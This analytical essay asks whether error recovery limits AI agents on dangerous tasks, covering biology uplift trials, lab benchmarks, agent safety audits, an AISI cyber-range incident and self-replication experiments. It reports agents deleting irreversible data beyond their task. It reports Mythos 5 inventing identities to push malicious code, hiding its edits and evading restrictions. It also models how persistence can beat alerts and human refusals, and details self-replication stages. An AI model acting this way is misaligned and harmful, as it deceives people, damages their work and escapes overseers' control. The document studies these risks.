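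The Los Alamos pilot is too small to add much. Three of five novices with OpenAI's o1 finished the experiment at the first attempt, compared with one of five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which is the help an AI adviser might give. The totals after a second attempt are unclear, because the text reports one extra success in the internet group but counts two.

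AISI reports from its own unpublished studies that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It does not give a success rate or say how people did without AI. Novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use did not clearly predict success at growing cells, but the estimate was too uncertain to contradict AISI's finding.

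### How good advice can add so little

The catch rate helps explain how models could outperform experts on paper and yet make no measurable difference to the main result of the trial. When a novice depends on an adviser, an error gets repaired only if several things all happen:

$$c = n \cdot d \cdot a \cdot r.$$

Here $n$ is the chance that the novice notices the error in time, $d$ the chance that the novice describes it well enough, $a$ the chance that the advice is right, and $r$ the chance that the novice carries out the remedy properly. Troubleshooting tests measure $a$.

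Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which goes wrong 30% of the time, and a novice has $n = 0.5$, $d = 0.6$ and $r = 0.6$. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the effect. If the novice finds the right cause 20% of the time with the internet and 80% of the time with AI, the chance of finishing rises only from 3.3% to 5.1%, a difference of one or two people in groups as large as those in the trial. If the same AI advised somebody who noticed every error, described it well and carried out every remedy properly, the chance of finishing would be 54%.

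Some evidence suggests that the novice's part was weak. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a sample's appearance is often the best clue to what has gone wrong and may be hard for a beginner to describe. But the number of images people uploaded did not predict success at growing cells, so a lack of images was probably not the main problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach manual skills better than text does, which would make $r$ the weak point.

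Zhang and colleagues found further signs that people get less from AI models than the models can provide. On a test of molecular biology techniques and troubleshooting, the models scored 49% by themselves, while novices using AI scored 25%, even though nobody had to handle a sample. On other tests, the novices did about as well as the models or better, so adding a person does not always lower the score.

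Novices also have trouble spotting bad advice. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials or gave wrong sequences. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones no more often. A model can therefore introduce errors as well as fix them, and ordering the wrong material produces no error message. The failure may appear only days later, when it could have several other causes.

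Checking the AI's answers did not reliably protect people from errors either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 83% of participants with AI made some attempt to verify what it told them. Yet when participants with AI reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. Novices who feel certain have little reason to look for errors.

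One finding from the study supports the idea that AI helps mainly by correcting mistakes. A language model that read the participants' responses found major error corrections 37 percentage points more often when people had AI, although the interval runs from 6 to 67. Only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, so if the finding holds up, novices were getting help with their mistakes but didn't much value it.

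**The size of the trial** is a simpler explanation for the missing gain. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

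The few who finished also seem to have been unusually able or determined. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have completed both, but at least four did in one group and five in the other. If chance put a few more such people in one group than in the other, the imbalance could easily hide a moderate effect of AI.

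The AI group had got further than the internet group by the end, and some of its members might have finished with a few more weeks. But the internet group might also have caught up in that time, in which case AI would have made the work faster without changing who could do it.

The models used in the trial are now old. Participants received GPT-5 only on day 28, after most of the trial was over, and the group had only four hours of training in using AI. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, argues that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in other settings, because people need time to learn to use models well and other companies need time to build tools around the models. The author also proposes running large trials about twice a year, partly to keep up with new models, since four leading ones came out during this trial.

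No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the trial by Hong and colleagues as evidence on laboratory tasks. It contrasts that trial's results with the much larger gains Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks, and concludes that uplift may be greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the formula, such people would have higher values of $n$, $d$ and $r$, so the same advice would help them more.

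The trial suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have a very large effect on novices, but a moderate effect is quite possible. It is weak evidence about trained people, and even weaker evidence about an agent that does not need a person to notice its errors.

### When an agent does the work itself

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing such an agent. The benchmark, from SecureBio, gives agents computer-based laboratory tasks and the software to carry them out. One task is to design pieces of DNA that fit together into a longer sequence, and another is to write a program for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Software scores the results and gives partial credit for meeting some of the criteria.

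| | DNA design | Robot program |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level biologists, average | 33% | 20% |
| Eight AI models, range of averages | 70–100% | 51–100% |

The biologists had at least two years of programming experience and up to five hours for each task, but some still made programming errors. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the models outpaced the biologists most consistently in coding. The benchmark therefore compares agents with biologists partly on a skill that biologists do not depend on, and many would normally design DNA with a dedicated tool. Several models refused many of the design tasks, and the scores exclude those refusals.

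Both tasks suit agents because the instructions are public and a program either runs or does not. AISI found that longer design work was harder for 2025 models. They could retrieve the parts of a DNA design from online databases but struggled to complete the whole design. For example, they joined the parts in the wrong order.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a model from 2025. A person sent the model photographs of the robot and told it where the materials were. The model wrote a program, and the person tried to load it and passed any error message back word for word. The model consistently fixed these errors on the first try. Once the program loaded without errors, the robot ran it unchanged, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had assembled correctly in all three experiments.

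The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this was because it did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulation, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, a person kept trying to load the program and showing the model the error messages until no errors remained. The model repaired errors once it saw the messages, but apparently it could miss them when it had to look for them itself. Agents doing software and terminal work also depend heavily on error messages to notice their mistakes.

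Three successes are also too few to establish high reliability, since a procedure that works only half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. The model repaired only errors in the program, such as a wrong name for a piece of equipment. These appeared before the robot had touched any material, and fixing them took one more message. The experiment itself worked each time, so the model never had to find out why an experiment had failed.

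## Barriers that retrying does not remove

An agent that was very good at noticing its errors, finding their causes and repairing them could still fail to finish dangerous work. Some steps cannot be undone, and some mistakes alert a defender. The agent may also lack the knowledge, materials or accounts it needs, or depend on a person who refuses to help. These barriers count against the last premise of the argument, which is that nothing else would stop such an agent.

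### Errors that cannot be undone

Software can often restore an agent to its state before an error, but the run may still fail. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the original error would have been enough to save each of their 95 failed runs. It judged that this would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have failed again in the same way. In the remaining four, the error had spread to information that several agents shared.

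The 56 runs are weaker evidence of a separate barrier than they seem, because an agent that worked out why its plan had failed could go back and choose another. The notes in AgentRewind are meant for this purpose. The runs show that backups are not a complete remedy, but better diagnosis might have saved many of them. The figures also don't measure lasting damage in the outside world, because none of the runs changed a shared or outside system.

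To look for lasting damage, Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs for safety, including those that had solved the task. They used language models to judge whether each suspicious action was necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. They found 65 unsafe actions, most of them destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk.

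Many of these actions came late in long runs, when the agent's context was filling up and it cleared files or freed resources to keep going. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building software. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then completed its task. By most measures this was a successful recovery, because the agent read an error message, found the cause and removed it.

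The audit found fewer than three unsafe actions per hundred runs. The true number may be higher, because the audit began with a keyword search, and Rahman and colleagues found that simple pattern matching misses 77% of unsafe actions. The two judge models' judgments also differed most on safety.

An irreversible mistake stops an agent only if it ruins something the agent needs. Spoiling the only sample, for example, would end a laboratory project however good the agent was at recovering from errors. The agent's overall success rate therefore can't exceed its first-try success rate on such steps, as calculated earlier. Deleting somebody else's experiment would add to the harm without limiting the agent's success.

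### Alerts and refusals

A failed attempt may also alert someone who can end the run. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $s$, and each failed attempt gets the agent shut out with probability $a$. If the agent can keep trying until one of these happens, its chance of success is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,a}.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $s = 0.3$ and nobody is watching, the agent succeeds within five attempts 83% of the time, and it will eventually succeed if it never stops trying. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of getting the agent shut out, it succeeds within five attempts only 64% of the time, and unlimited attempts raise this to only 68%. To do better, the agent has to succeed more often on each attempt or make its failures less noticeable.

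An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 showed how alerts and refusals work in practice. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43.

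In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* (2026) reports that one of the false accounts claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and that the episode lasted 34.5 hours. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

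The refusal depended partly on luck. SC Media (2026) reports that a 24-year-old had warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as "narrow" in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier. A persistent agent can also get past this kind of protection by asking more people. If 98% of people would refuse a request, an agent that asked 50 people independently would have a 64% chance of finding at least one who agreed. This is much harder when people warn one another, as happened here.

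The agent had used an anonymity network to get past restrictions on the site that hosts the project, and this unusual traffic set off AISI's security alert. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran.

Persistence was one of the causes. AISI explains that the agent kept looking for ways to complete a hard task, and that some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope, but agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and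 reused, so those agents did not have to obtain that access themselves.

AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and does not know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. In September, AISI (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, also carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations.

Other people's refusal did work as a barrier in July. But a large part of recovery is trying another way after a setback, and in this case the setback was a person's objection. An agent that recovers better from technical errors may also push harder against people who say no, unless its developers train it to treat a refusal differently from an error message.

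### Knowledge, materials and accounts

Retrying can make up for missing knowledge only if the failures are informative. An agent that uses the wrong name for a setting can learn the right one from an error message, but one that doesn't understand how a program works internally may fail in much the same way each time. That may be why GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt. Missing knowledge is not a permanent barrier, though, because an agent can look things up and its successor may know more.

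Troubleshooting cannot produce an ingredient that a supplier refuses to sell. The novice trial in biology gave its participants a stocked laboratory, so it could not test whether they would have been able to get the materials themselves.

AISI's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 tests of the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. The seven leading models of the time that AISI tested were good at using cloud providers' websites and renting suitable machines, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use. AISI concluded that they would have trouble using ordinary financial services without human accomplices. It also expected scores on the identity check to rise soon as image-generating models improved.

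In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described identity checks as a step that models could not reliably complete. It also said that agents often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles, which is closer to the weakness central to the argument.

Identity checks may stop an agent that has escaped human control and is acting alone, but they may do little against misuse, because a criminal can open accounts for the agent or supply stolen ones.

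### Self-replication

Along with cyberattack and biology, self-replication is a useful third test of the claim because it combines software work, where error recovery works well, with obstacles that recovery may not remove. To replicate, an agent has to find another computer, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and get the copy running.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tests rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. AISI still considered success in the real world unlikely, because the tests were simplified and an agent would have to complete several of the real steps in sequence without being detected. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies on new machines and keep access to them.

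Testing each stage separately makes the whole job look easier than it is. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. One of RepliBench's headline results is even more lenient because it requires only one success in ten attempts. The best model had a better than even chance of achieving that on each of 15 of the 20 tests, which takes only a 7% chance of success per attempt.

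*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the stages together. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. The table shows how far three Claude models got, excluding runs in which the model refused. The Claude models copied an openly available model because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

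| Model and release | Broke in | Copied the model | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

The oldest of these models already broke in every time, so all of the improvement came later in the task. The later stages are mostly ordinary systems administration, such as moving very large files and installing and troubleshooting software. The agent gets fast feedback on this work and can usually try again. This is close to what the claim predicts, since skills that engineers want for everyday work seem to have removed an obstacle to a dangerous task.

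But Air and colleagues counted completed stages rather than errors and repairs, so better recovery may explain only part of the gain. They also tested openly available models and attributed most of those models' failures in the later stages to full context windows and file transfers that timed out.

A single success is also far from uncontrolled spread. The open model Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of first-generation runs. When Air and colleagues started new runs from successful copies, 9% produced a second generation, and 6% of the next set produced a third. If those rates were independent, about one in 900 attempts would produce all three generations. Air and colleagues did demonstrate one three-generation chain with a newer and smaller model, on machines in several countries.

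**The gap between tests and reality** therefore has more than one explanation. In 2025, it was partly due to the difficulty of getting a copy of the model to run, but that difficulty shrank greatly within a year, at least on easy targets. The servers in the experiment had no defences, and each had a single, easily exploited weakness. The agent also knew in advance which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in the real world is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

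Defenders could in principle notice the large file transfers and unusual computing activity. But each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. Model refusals were another obstacle, but an inconsistent one, with GPT-5.4 refusing in 46 of 82 runs and Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40.

These other barriers may be strong, but the experiment did not test most of them. Some might block only one route. An agent that takes over a server does not need an account to rent one, so failing an identity check would not stop it.

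Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed, one of them RepliBench, had conflicting results. They see a substantial gap between completing the component tasks and replicating under realistic conditions. Their rating describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of replication, and it covers only models available up to mid-2025, before the largest gains that Air and colleagues measured. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly, which could leave part of the gap unmeasured.

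### Whether recovery is a separate cause

One could object that recovery is only a by-product of general competence. A model that knows more about software makes fewer errors and also understands error messages better. On this view, long tasks become possible because the model knows more, and its better recovery is one result of that knowledge.

Some of the evidence fits this objection. In ReInBench, the later of the two Claude models made fewer errors and repaired a larger share of those it made. A comparison between models released months apart cannot show which changes came from better recovery, because nearly everything about the models may have improved.

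Expert opinion doesn't single out recovery either. For AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the institute interviewed experts about what separates current AI from systems that could automate most cognitive labour. Three of the limitations it describes involve handling errors:

- Long tasks require an agent to correct itself along the way.
- Messy environments confront it with unexpected obstacles.
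- Unreliable steps add up to larger failures.

Three other barriers have less to do with errors. Models struggle with work whose quality is hard to verify, with learning on the job, and with producing original ideas. The experts therefore treated self-correction as one of several problems. Most of them expected that developers could reach such systems by scaling up language models, and the interviews were not specifically about dangerous tasks. According to the post, people also have an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but METR's 2026 estimates suggest that this threshold is out of date for software work.

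The best reply to the objection is that developers can train and measure recovery, or at least parts of it, without much change in general competence. Scout, the small verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained, located first mistakes better than models with far more general ability. Li and Cai's training improved recovery where ordinary reinforcement learning had barely helped, and AgentRewind raised success without changing the model.

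This reply has limits. Scout learned to detect errors but not to repair them, Li and Cai's gain was small, and AgentRewind relied on an automatic checker. Most importantly, showing that recovery can improve separately doesn't show that it caused the leading models' progress. It probably contributed, but nobody has shown how much.

Even if the objection is right, several dangerous abilities could still advance together, because general competence would improve them all. Tests of general ability should give reasonable warning if recovery improves only with general competence. But if recovery can improve on its own, a few hundred lines of scaffold code might make an existing model considerably more capable, and a safety test using the old scaffold would miss the change.

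### Experiments that could decide

One useful experiment would plant errors in otherwise identical runs. Researchers would stop an agent partway through a task, save its context and its surroundings, and make many copies. In half of the copies they would plant an error that ruins the task unless the agent repairs it, and then let all the copies continue. The catch rate for that error would be roughly

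$$c \approx \frac{P(\text{success with the planted error})}{P(\text{success without it})}.$$

If the agent finished 60% of the clean copies and 15% of the copies with planted errors, it would have caught about a quarter of those errors. A newer model that had only become better at avoiding errors would finish more of the clean copies, but the ratio of the two completion rates would stay about the same. To be realistic, the planted errors should come from the model's own failed runs.

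Another experiment would add human correction while holding everything else fixed. An expert would watch each run and step in after every error, varying the amount of help between groups of runs.

| What the expert supplies | What a large gain over the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|
| A neutral request to check the work | The agent could find errors but did not look for them |
| Word that a particular step failed | Detection was the weak point |
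| The cause of the failure as well | Diagnosis was the weak point |
| A repair as well | Carrying out the repair was the weak point |

If success stayed low even when the expert repaired every error, something other than recovery would be limiting the agent. But explaining an error's cause often teaches the agent about the subject, so the expert would have to avoid revealing knowledge needed for the rest of the task.

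To check whether error recovery is a shared bottleneck, researchers would have to test the same agents on harmless stand-ins for several kinds of dangerous work, such as cyber ranges and laboratory tasks with safe materials. If the bottleneck is shared, error correction should greatly improve performance on all of them. A large gain on the cyber ranges but a small one on the laboratory tasks would suggest that recovery is a bottleneck for cyberattacks but not a shared one.

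AISI's range tests, the novice trial in biology and the self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues did not include either comparison. The attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign corrected Claude's false reports, but there was no matching campaign without their help. Anthropic came closer when it reran Mythos 5 from the same point in its record, adding only signs that the target was real. But that experiment tested whether the model would stop doing harm, not whether correction would help it complete a dangerous task.

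The 50 pairs of stuck runs in the AgentRewind study are a closer model for such an experiment, although they involved ordinary engineering. The study showed that being able to go back helped, but not whether the agents that remained stuck had misdiagnosed their errors or lacked the knowledge to solve the task.
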